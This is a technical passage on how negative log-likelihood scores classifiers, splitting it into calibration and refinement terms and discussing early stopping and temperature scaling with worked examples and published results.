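The gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is the one-hot label. Averaged over many fresh cases that look alike to the classifier, it becomes p − q, where q holds the true class frequencies, so it is zero when p = q. But a network can fit its training photographs one by one, and on those the gradient pushes each output all the way to the recorded label.

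To see what overconfidence costs on fresh data, take a two-class model that is right with frequency a and always states confidence c. Its expected loss is

L(c) = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The derivative, −a/c + (1 − a)/(1 − c), is zero only at c = a, which is the minimum. With a = 0.9 the loss splits as follows:

| Stated confidence | Share from correct predictions | Share from errors | Expected loss |
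|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.460 | 0.092 | 0.551 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.230 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.461 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.691 | 0.692 |
| 0.9999 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

A model that is right nine times out of ten and whose confidence is always 0.999 scores about the same as a coin flip (0.693). Each additional 9 in the confidence adds another 0.23. The loss also rises faster above the correct value of 0.9 than below it. A confidence of about 0.996, which is ten points too high, gives about the same loss as 0.6, which is thirty points too low.

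Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that training can produce the worst scores in this table. They study logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many input dimensions as training cases. Because of the noise, no boundary separates the classes in the population, but with so many dimensions some boundary always separates the training sample. If gradient descent runs to its limit, the expected loss on new data is infinite and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. If it stops at the right time, the expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, so the result shows that a good time exists but doesn't give a practical rule for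 finding it.

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, had proved a similar guarantee for shallow neural networks trained with early stopping, but not that early stopping is necessary. Wu and colleagues also compare early stopping with a penalty on large weights, which likewise keeps the logits from growing. For a matching penalty strength, the ratio between the lengths of the two methods' weight vectors is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between the vectors is at most 45 degrees.

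### When one-hot predictions do win

Certainty is the right forecast if the input fully determines the label and the classifier has learned the rule. Then a = 1, and the expected loss is −ln c, which falls to zero as c approaches 1. Reading printed digits comes close to this, but predicting whether a patient will have a second heart attack does not. In the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the validation loss grows only if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies some validation case. If it classifies them all correctly with a positive margin, enlarging the logits lowers the validation loss as well as the training loss.

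Noise-free labels are not enough by themselves. A classifier that gets 10% of perfectly labelled photographs wrong still has a = 0.9, so the table above applies to it. The relevant quantity is how often the predicted class is right given the classifier's output, which the classifier's own mistakes reduce.

Nearly one-hot predictions can also score better than calibrated ones by luck, when the model makes no errors on a small test set. A model with 99% accuracy gets all of 50 cases right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Its NLL is then 0.0001 if it reports a confidence of 0.9999, and 0.010 if it reports the calibrated 0.99. With one error in the 50, the overconfident predictions score worse, at 0.184 against 0.102. Their expected NLL is also worse, at 0.092 against 0.056. A researcher with 50 test cases will therefore usually see the overconfident predictions ahead by a small margin,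 and see them far behind the rest of the time. With 1,000 cases, they come out ahead only if there are two errors or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

The same odds apply when someone reports the NLL separately for a small part of a large test set, such as a rare class with 50 examples.

### What a single label hides

Most image benchmarks record one label per image, which may hide disagreement among annotators. Suppose seven of ten annotators call a blurred photograph a cat and three call it a fox. The probabilities a classifier should report depend on how the benchmark's makers turn those votes into a label.

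If they keep the label of one annotator picked at random, a report of 0.7 for cat has an expected loss of 0.611 and a report of 0.99 has 1.389. The average over many such photographs then favours the classifier that reproduces the split, although the score on any one photograph says little. If they keep the majority vote, the label is always "cat". The report of 0.7 now costs 0.357 and the report of 0.99 costs 0.010. Majority voting has turned an ambiguous photograph into a noise-free one, and a low NLL now shows that the classifier predicts the vote well, not that it knows how far people disagree. (On photographs that split annotators evenly, a different panel might vote differently, so some randomness survives.)

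If the benchmark's makers keep the vote shares (0.7, 0, 0.3) as the label, the cross-entropy on that single photograph is 0.611 for the honest report and 1.389 for the confident one, so the honest report scores better without averaging over many photographs. Benchmarks with labels of this kind are well suited to testing whether a classifier recognises ambiguity. Gupta and colleagues allow for ambiguous inputs by letting the probability of a class given an image take values other than 0 or 1.

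The same difficulty arises when the label records a natural event. A forest fire spreads only once, so a forecaster has a single outcome to check a probability against. In *Has the Deep Neural Network Learned the Stochastic Process?*, Kumar, Kang and colleagues (2024) simulated a forest fire 1,000 times from the same starting point and counted how often each cell of a 64 × 64 grid burned. The counts estimate each cell's true probability of burning, which a record of a real fire can't provide.

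### Training curves from 2017 and later

In the best-known example of rising test loss, Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They lowered the step size tenfold at epochs 250 and 375 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Test error and test NLL both dropped at epoch 250, but the NLL then rose while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network gained accuracy at the expense of the quality of its probabilities, and that overfitting in such networks appears in the probabilities before the predicted classes. They also found that strengthening the penalty on large weights kept improving calibration well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. They do not claim to have shown a cause, but the theory of logit growth predicts this pattern.

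Soudry and colleagues published more detailed figures in the same year, from a network trained on CIFAR-10 with no penalty on its weights:

| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

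They argue that the validation loss rises because the model's weights are getting larger, not because the model is getting worse, and they advise researchers to use the error rate to decide when to stop training. That advice suits someone who needs only the predicted class. A forecaster with the network's final accuracy of 91.1% who gave every prediction a probability of 91.1%, and split the rest evenly among the other nine classes, would have a loss of 0.50. The network's loss at epoch 4000 is more than twice that, so anyone using its probabilities would do better to replace its confidence in each prediction with that constant. At epoch 50 the network does better, with a loss of 0.52 against 0.65 for a constant forecaster with the network's accuracy at that epoch.

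Not all later networks have followed this pattern. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers and found that several of the newest families were both accurate and well calibrated. When they varied training steps and training images separately within one family, longer training made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, as logit growth would suggest. The number of images had no significant effect on calibration.

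Some widely used networks are now underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three image networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which other groups had released some years earlier. All three were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. In the two-class formula, a model that is right 86.2% of the time loses about 0.03 nats if its stated confidence is 9.4 points too low, and about 0.07 nats if it is 9.4 points too high. Miscalibration can therefore add quite different amounts to the NLL of two models with the same ECE.

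Hekler and colleagues describe these networks as products of extensive pretraining and advanced regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Label smoothing, one technique that limits confidence, replaces the one-hot label with, for example, 0.9 for the recorded class and 0.1 divided among the others. The gradient p − y then reaches zero at finite logits, so training no longer pushes them to grow without limit. A network that learns to assign 0.9 to its predicted class and is right 95% of the time is underconfident.

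Their results also suggest that the direction of the error may not stay the same between datasets. On a newer ImageNet test set, the ECE of the three underconfident networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, because accuracy dropped while confidence stayed about the same, and the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The ImageNet results also did not hold on four sets of medical images.

The old pattern persists in networks that see the same data many times. *Rethinking Early Stopping* tracks the validation loss of an 18-layer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The part of the loss due to miscalibration and the part due to poor separation of the classes reached their lowest points at different epochs. The paper adds that models which see a huge dataset once are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning them for a particular task can undo this. Repeated passes over a small dataset again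 push the predictions towards the recorded labels.

### Two published objections

Bench and colleagues, who compared uncertainty methods for detecting atrial fibrillation, write that NLL "can be optimised by overconfident predictions". This is correct for NLL as a training loss. They also apply it to NLL as a metric for comparing results, where their own results contradict it, as does the arithmetic outside the noise-free and lucky cases above.

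Their reliability diagrams show that the two baseline networks, the ones that scored worse than an even guess, were overconfident. Both had a higher NLL than every other network, and the recalibrated versions of the others scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The cleanest comparison is between a network and itself with rescaled logits, since rescaling leaves the ranking of the patients' signals unchanged. For one such network, which ranked 85% of pairs correctly before and after, the change was as follows:

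| Signals | NLL before rescaling | NLL after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.053 | 0.691 |
| Without atrial fibrillation | 0.512 | 0.530 |
| With atrial fibrillation | 1.949 | 0.959 |

Lower confidence slightly increased the loss on the signals without the condition, where the network was mostly right, and halved it on those with the condition, where confident errors were common. This reflects the asymmetry of the logarithm: lowering confidence reduces the loss on a confident error by much more than it raises the loss on a correct prediction.

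Kumar and colleagues raise the opposite objection. They write that proper scoring rules, including cross-entropy, "promote sharpness by penalizing uncertain predictions", and that this makes them unsuitable for judging whether a network has learned a random process. But because the score is proper, a forecaster cannot improve its expected score on any one event by overstating its certainty. Even a perfect forecaster of a random event has an expected loss above zero, so scores from different processes are not comparable. A network may look worse on a more random fire simply because that fire is harder to predict.

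Their experiments mix the two kinds of comparison. They trained networks on simulated fires, epidemics and stock markets at several levels of randomness and tested each network at every level. ECE was lowest when the training and test levels matched, while the mean squared error, a proper score closely related to the Brier score, only partly followed this pattern. Much of the difference comes from comparing across test levels, because the unavoidable part of a proper score changes with the test level and ECE has no such part.

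Their point about the single observed outcome is stronger. The 4,096 cells of one simulated fire depend on one another because fire spreads between neighbouring cells, so one fire provides far less evidence than 4,096 independent cases. A network with the right probabilities can therefore score worse than an overconfident one that happened to predict the fire's direction, just as a calibrated forecaster can over 50 cases.

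## Splitting the score into calibration and refinement

Two classifiers can have the same high NLL for different reasons. One may output probabilities that do not match the observed frequencies, while the other outputs accurate probabilities that do not separate the classes. An exact identity splits the expected NLL into one term for each problem.

### The two terms

Take all the photographs to which a classifier gives the same output p, say 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and let c be the true class frequencies among them. If 70% of these photographs show cats, c is (0.7, 0.3). The average loss in the group splits into a divergence and an entropy, just as in the proof that log loss is proper:

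−Σₖ cₖ ln pₖ = KL(c‖p) + H(c)

For this group, 0.765 = 0.154 + 0.611. Averaging over all the outputs that the classifier produces, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

expected NLL = E[KL(c‖p)] + E[H(c)]

The average divergence is the calibration term. It is zero only if the stated probabilities equal the true frequencies for every output. The average entropy is the refinement term, which is zero only if each output determines the true class.

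The refinement term depends on which cases share an output, not on the probabilities the classifier assigns to them. If the classifier had assigned 0.6 instead of 0.9 to the same photographs, the divergence would have been 0.022 instead of 0.154, and the entropy would still have been 0.611. The logistic curve from the staircase example has an expected loss of 0.42, of which 0.07 is calibration and 0.35 refinement. The flat forecast of 0.5 has a calibration term of zero and a refinement term of 0.69.

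### From weather forecasts to classifiers

The split began in weather forecasting, with the Brier score. In 1963 the meteorologist Frederick Sanders described forecasting as two steps: sorting occasions by how likely the event seems, and labelling each group with a probability. He showed that the Brier score is the sum of two terms, one measuring each step. *Rethinking Early Stopping* credits him with this two-term version, but *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) credits a 1972 paper by Allan Murphy.

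In the early 1980s, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg extended the split to every proper score for events with two outcomes. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended it to any finite number of classes. The argument is the same as the one above for log loss, but with each score's own divergence and entropy. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared distance between p and c, and the entropy is 1 − Σₖ cₖ².

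Murphy also published a version with three terms in 1973, which Bröcker generalises as well. It replaces the refinement term with a difference:

E[H(c)] = H(π) − E[KL(c‖π)]

π is the overall class frequencies of the test set, and H(π) is the expected NLL of a forecaster who always reports them. The amount subtracted, which Bröcker calls resolution, measures how far the class frequencies in the classifier's groups depart from π. This version helps when comparing test sets with different class frequencies. On a two-class set where 90% of the cases belong to one class, a refinement term of 0.30 is only slightly better than the 0.325 a forecaster would get by ignoring the photographs. On a balanced two-class set, where that baseline is 0.693, it is a large improvement.

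The names vary between papers. Bröcker calls the calibration term the "reliability term", although a high value means an unreliable forecast. Kull and Flach point out that Murphy used "resolution" for two different quantities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* uses "sharpness" for what Bröcker calls resolution, while Bench and colleagues use it for the concentration of the predicted probabilities.

### Three classifiers

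Three invented classifiers for a two-class task show what each term responds to. Each is equally accurate whichever class it predicts.

| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | NLL | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Always 99% | 0.240 | 0.041 | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| B | 80% | Always 80% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| C | 80% | 99% on half the cases, 61% on the other half | 0.362 | 0 | 0.362 | 0.248 |

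For A, the refinement term is the entropy of a 95% chance, −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199, and the calibration term is the divergence between that chance and the stated 99%. C is calibrated because its stated confidences, 99% on the easy half and 61% on the hard half, match its accuracy on each half. Its overall accuracy is (99% + 61%) / 2 = 80%, and its refinement term is the average of the two entropies, 0.056 for the easy half and 0.669 for the hard half.

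A is overconfident and B is perfectly calibrated, yet A's NLL is less than half of B's. A's calibration term is 0.041 higher than B's, but its refinement term is 0.302 lower. Even if A always stated 99.99% confidence, its NLL would be 0.461, still lower than B's. A's NLL would exceed B's only above a stated confidence of about 99.995%, and at 99.999% it would be 0.576.

How much a calibration error adds to the NLL depends on where it falls on the confidence scale, as well as on its direction. A's confidence is four percentage points too high, which adds 0.041 nats. A classifier with 54% confidence and 50% accuracy would have the same ECE, 0.04, but a calibration term of only 0.003 nats. The Brier score is less sensitive to where the error falls. Calibration accounts for 0.003 of A's Brier score of 0.098, or about 3%, compared with 17% of its NLL.

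### How much of the complaint survives

Lane and others object that NLL conflates accuracy with calibration, and comparing A with B supports them. A reader who sees only the scores, 0.240 for A and 0.500 for B, cannot tell that A is the one whose stated probabilities are wrong. Anyone who trusts A's 99% will expect one error in a hundred cases and get five.

Sufficiency, an idea Bröcker takes from DeGroot and Fienberg, helps check whether the NLL ranks A and B correctly. One forecaster is sufficient for another if randomising the first one's forecasts can produce forecasts with the same statistical properties as the second's. A's owner can imitate B by reversing one prediction in six at random and stating 80% for all of them, since 0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.80. B's owner cannot imitate A. Bröcker proves that a sufficient forecaster's refinement term is at least as low as the other's under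 every strictly proper score. Once A's owner relabels the 99% as 95%, A therefore beats B on all such scores, so A's lower NLL correctly identified it as the better model to recalibrate.

Without the relabelling there is no such guarantee, as the 99.999% version of A shows. Bröcker warns that a score may rank miscalibrated forecasts either way, because one forecaster's poor calibration can outweigh the other's poor resolution. The ranking can also depend on the choice of score when neither forecaster can imitate the other. This is true of A and C, because C is right 99% of the time on some cases, an accuracy A never reaches, but is wrong far more often overall. Log loss and the Brier score both favour A here.

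B and C have the same accuracy and are both perfectly calibrated, but C's NLL is 0.138 nats lower because its probabilities distinguish hard cases from easy ones. The refinement term therefore cannot be the same thing as accuracy. Most people would call C's ability to separate these cases good uncertainty, but neither accuracy nor calibration error detects it. This is why Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, object to papers that report only those two numbers. C is also sufficient for B, since anyone with C's predictions can reproduce B's by predicting 80% everywhere, so C scores better than B on every strictly proper score.

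Accuracy limits how low the refinement term can go. For a given accuracy, a calibrated two-class classifier has the highest refinement term if it assigns the same confidence to every case. It has the lowest if it assigns 100% confidence to some cases, and gets them right, and 50% to the rest.

| Accuracy | Lowest refinement term | Highest refinement term |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.277 | 0.500 |
| 85% | 0.208 | 0.423 |
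| 90% | 0.139 | 0.325 |
| 95% | 0.069 | 0.199 |

No calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy can match A's 0.240, however well it separates hard cases from easy ones. The NLL ranges for 80% and 85% accuracy overlap a great deal, so the less accurate of two such classifiers can easily get the lower NLL by separating them better. The complaint is therefore strongest when accuracies are far apart. When they are close, most of a gap in NLL can come from calibration or from how well each classifier separates hard cases from easy ones, both of which are aspects of uncertainty. This may be why Saran and colleagues' three methods had comparable accuracy but different NLLs on single-cell data, although one can't tell which aspect was responsible without the calibration and refinement terms.

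### Irreducible loss and grouping loss

The refinement term still mixes two things. Some of it would remain for any classifier given the same inputs, because the inputs do not settle the class. The rest arises because the classifier gives the same output to cases that differ. Kull and Flach call these the irreducible loss and the grouping loss. If q is the vector of true class probabilities given the full input, then

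E[H(c)] = E[KL(q‖c)] + E[H(q)]

where the divergence is the grouping loss and the entropy is the irreducible loss. The whole expected NLL is then calibration plus grouping plus irreducible loss. Kull and Flach call the first two together the epistemic loss, since a perfect model with the same inputs would avoid both.

Their worked example has eight cases with two features each, and a model that uses only the first feature. The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 in four cases, three of which belong to class 1, and 0.3 in the other four, two of which do. The calibrated probabilities for the two groups are 0.75 and 0.5. But the second feature divides the first group into two cases that certainly belong to class 1 and two that each have a 50% chance of doing so. The model ignores this feature and gives all four cases the same probability, so replacing 0.9 with another value cannot separate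 the two pairs.

| Probabilities stated | NLL | Calibration | Grouping | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.717 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.684 | 0.056 | 0.108 | 0.520 |

A second model in the example predicts 0.4 where the first predicts 0.3. This changes only the calibration term, because both models sort the cases into the same groups.

Kull and Flach also divide the calibration term. One part, the adjustment loss, comes from a mismatch between the classifier's average output and the overall class frequencies. The first model's average probability for class 1 is 0.6, but 62.5% of the cases belong to class 1. Multiplying each class's probabilities by a suitable weight (here 1.18 for class 1 and 1 for class 2) and rescaling them to sum to one makes the averages match. Kull and Flach prove that this correction always lowers the log loss if the averages differed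 and the class frequencies are known exactly. It doesn't require labels for individual cases. Adding 0.025 to every class 1 probability instead raises the log loss from 0.717 to 0.732, although it is the right correction for the Brier score. The weights remove only 0.002 of the 0.090 calibration loss, so a classifier whose averages match can still be badly calibrated. Kull and Flach criticize some papers for calling such classifiers calibrated.

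Grouping loss matters most to the people the predictions are about. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated, but the group may consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The stated risk is then wrong for everyone, and grouping loss accounts for 0.423 of the 0.673 nats in the refinement term.

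### Estimating the grouping loss

The grouping loss depends on the true probabilities q, but a test set usually has only one label for each input, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They sort predictions into 15 bins by confidence, as for a reliability diagram. Within each bin, they fit a decision tree to half of the data, using the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to find regions where the classifier is right unusually often or unusually rarely. They then measure the accuracy in each region on the other half. If a bin has an accuracy of 70% overall, but 60% in one region and 80% in another, the classifier has grouped together cases that it could have told apart.

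The spread of these accuracies is only part of the grouping loss, since cases within a region may also differ. But two errors push the raw estimate upwards. Accuracies measured in small regions vary by chance even if the true ones are equal, and a bin contains cases with somewhat different confidences, whose accuracies ought to differ. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of each error. On simulated data with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate was close to the true value, but below it, when the regions were small enough, whereas the raw estimate was far too high.

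They applied the method to image classifiers trained on ImageNet and to BART, a language model trained to sort questions into five topics. The figures below use the Brier score's scale, not nats, and concern only whether the predicted answer was right. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The last column gives the grouping loss after isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a fitted accuracy that never decreases as the confidence rises.

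| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (at least) | Grouping loss after recalibration (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary ImageNet | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| BART, the five topics it had learned | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, five new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

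On ImageNet-R, ConvNeXt Tiny had a grouping loss at least twice its calibration loss. Recalibration removed almost all of the calibration loss but left the network strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another. From the images, Perez-Lebel and colleagues thought that the tree had picked up how realistic an image was and what kind of rendition it showed. They found little or no grouping loss on familiar data, but their method gives only a lower bound, so it may have missed some. They say that an upper bound would be needed to show that a model has little or no grouping loss.

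These results qualify the case for relabelling. A classifier can have a low calibration term, with probabilities that are right on average, and still be systematically wrong for recognisable kinds of case. These errors raise the NLL, but we can't distinguish their effect from the randomness of the task using one test set.

### Refinement as the best score after relabelling

Estimating the two terms directly is hard because most classifiers give a slightly different output for every input, so each group of cases with the same output has only one member. The observed class frequencies in that group are then a one-hot vector, and the whole NLL falls in the calibration term. Binning similar outputs avoids this with two classes but becomes unworkable with a hundred, because the bins would have to cover every combination of a hundred probabilities.

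*Rethinking Early Stopping*, first posted in 2025, gives a more convenient formula. For any proper loss, the refinement term is the lowest expected loss that anyone can reach by post-processing the classifier's output:

refinement term = min over g of the expected loss of g(p)

Here g can be any function that turns one probability vector into another. The calibration term is the expected loss before post-processing minus this minimum. As in the earlier proof for calibrated predictors, the best g replaces each output with the true class frequencies c, and the loss that remains is E[H(c)]. A reader can therefore estimate both terms by fitting g and computing the NLL before and after applying it.

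Even one crude relabelling gives an upper limit on the refinement term. For the CIFAR-10 network whose validation loss reached 1.18, replacing every confidence with the average accuracy would have given a loss of 0.50. Its refinement term was therefore at most about 0.50, and its calibration term was at least 0.68, more than half of the loss.

Recalibration cannot lower the refinement term, because a function applied to the classifier's output can merge groups of cases but cannot split one. If the function keeps different outputs different, the term stays the same. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all the logits by one fitted number. Isotonic regression can give several confidences the same value, which merges groups and may raise the refinement term slightly.

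In practice, g has to come from a restricted family. An unrestricted g that minimized the loss on a validation set would map each output to its recorded label, and the loss would drop to zero. *Rethinking Early Stopping* recommends temperature scaling for neural networks because fitting only one number leaves little room for overfitting. For model A, a temperature of 1.56 turns 99% into 95%, which removes the whole calibration term. If a network's miscalibration has a more complicated shape, a single temperature will remove only part of it, and the estimated refinement term will include the remainder.

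The paper identifies a case where a single temperature can reduce the calibration term to zero. Suppose that two classes are equally common, that each class's features follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, and that the two distributions are mirror images of each other. A linear classifier's behaviour then depends on two numbers, which the paper calls the expertise level and the confidence level. The expertise level measures how well the classifier's direction agrees with that of the best possible classifier, and the confidence level measures the size of its weights. The refinement term depends only on expertise, and the calibration term is zero when the two levels are equal. Rescaling the logits changes confidence but not expertise, so some temperature makes the levels equal if the classifier does better than chance. If the classes are not equally common, the correction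 also needs an added constant.

### Two minima during training

Ordinary training does nothing to keep these two levels equal. Once a network has separated its training set, its logits keep growing, which raises the calibration term on new data. The refinement term may keep falling at the same time, because the network is still learning to separate the classes better. Validation NLL is the sum of the two terms, and it reaches its minimum between the points where each term is lowest.

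This explains the curve that Guo and colleagues published in 2017, on which test NLL rose while test error fell. It also gives a reason to be wary of the common practice of keeping the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* argues that this epoch is a compromise that minimizes neither term. Since a temperature can repair calibration after training, the paper recommends choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, because that loss estimates the refinement term. The chosen epoch may not have the lowest raw validation loss.

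To measure the gain, the researchers trained an 18-layer residual network and a wider one, ten times each, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They held back 10% of the training data for validation and trained for 300 epochs. In the table, both test NLL columns show results after temperature scaling, so the difference between them comes only from the choice of epoch.

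| Network and data | Test NLL, epoch chosen by validation NLL | Test NLL, epoch chosen by refinement | Accuracy of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6%, 95.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9%, 96.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2%, 73.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4%, 78.5% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9%, 97.0% |
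| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3%, 97.3% |

On CIFAR-100 the gain is about 3%, well outside the uncertainty from the ten runs, and accuracy hardly changed. The networks from the later epoch assigned their probabilities better, much as C does compared with B. Part of the gain may be calibration, though, since the ECE that remained after temperature scaling also fell, from about 0.02 to 0.016. On CIFAR-10 the networks also became slightly more accurate, and on SVHN the choice of epoch made almost no difference.

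Results on tables of mixed data, such as medical or financial records, were less consistent. The researchers tested boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 datasets. Choosing the epoch by refinement helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, which left about 1,600 or more for validation. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, since fitting even one number to a few hundred cases adds error. Choosing the epoch by accuracy, which also ignores miscalibration, often gave a poor NLL even after temperature scaling.

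Their theoretical analysis covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where a stronger penalty corresponds to an earlier training epoch. Choosing the penalty by refinement lowers the loss by 2% in one setting and by up to 25% in the most favourable settings. The analysis also shows that calibration does not always deteriorate first. When most features are equally informative, the calibration term reaches its minimum at a stronger penalty, which matches the image networks. When only a few features among many carry the information, as may happen in genomics, the refinement term reaches its minimum first. With such data, training until the validation NLL stops falling may go past the point where the model separates the classes best, and fitting a temperature afterwards cannot recover the lost separation.

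## Comparing two classifiers fairly

One classifier can have a higher NLL than another just because it states its confidence too strongly, and a single fitted number often repairs this fault. A fair comparison repairs both models first, then asks how much of the remaining gap reflects accuracy and how much could be chance. It takes six steps:

1. Score both models on the same test cases, and keep the loss on every case as well as the average.
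2. For each model separately, fit a temperature on held-out labelled cases by minimising NLL.
3. Apply the two temperatures and score both models on the test cases again.
4. Report each model's accuracy beside its scores.
5. Subtract one model's loss from the other's, case by case, and compute the mean of these differences and its standard error.
6. Compare the gap before scaling with the gap after it.

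The part of the NLL gap that temperature scaling removes came from miscalibration that a single temperature can fix. The part that remains is mostly a difference in the refinement term, and much of that usually goes along with a difference in accuracy. If the remaining gap is smaller than about two standard errors, the test set isn't enough to distinguish the models reliably.

### Fitting a temperature

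Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017, but the parameter is older. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether a two-class forecaster was calibrated.

To fit the temperature T, a researcher runs the trained classifier on labelled cases not used in training and stores the logits. For each trial value of T, she divides the logits by T, applies softmax and computes the NLL. She keeps the T with the lowest NLL and applies it unchanged to the test cases. The network runs only once per case, so the search takes a fraction of a second.

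Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a prediction. Guo and colleagues also tried multiplying the logits by a full matrix, which for 100 classes meant fitting 10,000 weights on 5,000 validation images. On CIFAR-100, the matrix raised the error of their 110-layer network from 27.8% to 38.8% and its NLL from 1.498 to 2.564. A single temperature lowered the NLL to 1.044.

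Mattei and Loureiro show that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so the search for T can't get stuck in a false minimum. At the best T, the average loss on the held-out cases equals the average entropy of the rescaled probabilities, which is the loss we would expect if those probabilities were correct. Model A from the last section always assigns 99% to its answer but is right 95% of the time. Its actual loss is 0.240 and its expected loss is only 0.056, so T has to rise. At T = 1.56 both are 0.199.

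Temperature scaling fails if the model makes no errors on the held-out cases. The NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted model gives every prediction a probability near 1. Mattei and Loureiro consider a held-out set that is too small the more realistic cause of this failure. One of their remedies is to require T to be at least 1, so that scaling can't make a model more confident.

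T can also be fitted without the logits, because the logarithms of the published probabilities work equally well. They differ from the logits only by a constant that is the same for every class, and softmax cancels it.

The held-out cases used to fit a temperature need to resemble the test cases. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on synthetic questions raised the NLL on a public dataset of user requests from 0.123 to 0.232. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling raised the calibration error of a LLaMA language model from 0.178 to 0.251 on data from a different distribution. Small differences may be harmless, though. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), temperatures fitted on correctly spelled French questions also lowered the NLL of all six language models on misspelled versions.

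The fitted temperature is fairly stable with enough cases of the right kind. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, fitted temperatures for two language models on 20 random halves of each question set. For the model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,816 English questions, the fitted temperature averaged 8.7, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across halves. A temperature that high reflects extreme overconfidence. The model had answered 69% of the questions with more than 99% confidence, but only 66% of those answers were right.

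### A worked comparison

We can compare the overconfident model A from earlier with a second model that, on the same two-class task, is right 94% of the time and always assigns 94% probability to its predicted class.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | NLL before scaling | Fitted T | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 95% | 99% | 0.240 | 1.56 | 0.199 |
| Calibrated | 94% | 94% | 0.227 | 1.00 | 0.227 |

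The calibrated model's negative log-likelihood is 0.013 lower than the other model's before scaling and 0.028 higher after it. Scaling does not improve the calibrated model's score, because its stated confidence already matches its accuracy. Once both models are calibrated, the entire gap comes from the one-point difference in accuracy, since neither model distinguishes easy cases from hard ones.

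Which result matters depends on how people will use the models. If nobody will recalibrate the overconfident model, its users will see its 99% probabilities unchanged, and the rival is the better choice, as the raw scores indicate. If labelled cases are available, recalibration takes very little work, and the scaled scores show which model to choose.

A reversal of this kind appears in the 2017 results of Guo and colleagues, for two networks that classify CIFAR-100 images:

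| Network | Test error | NLL before scaling | NLL after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer residual network | 27.8% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| Wide residual network | 28.0% | 1.343 | 1.057 |

The wide network leads by 0.154 in negative log-likelihood before temperature scaling and trails by 0.012 after it, so its lead came almost entirely from a better temperature. The published averages aren't enough to tell whether the 0.012 difference is more than chance.

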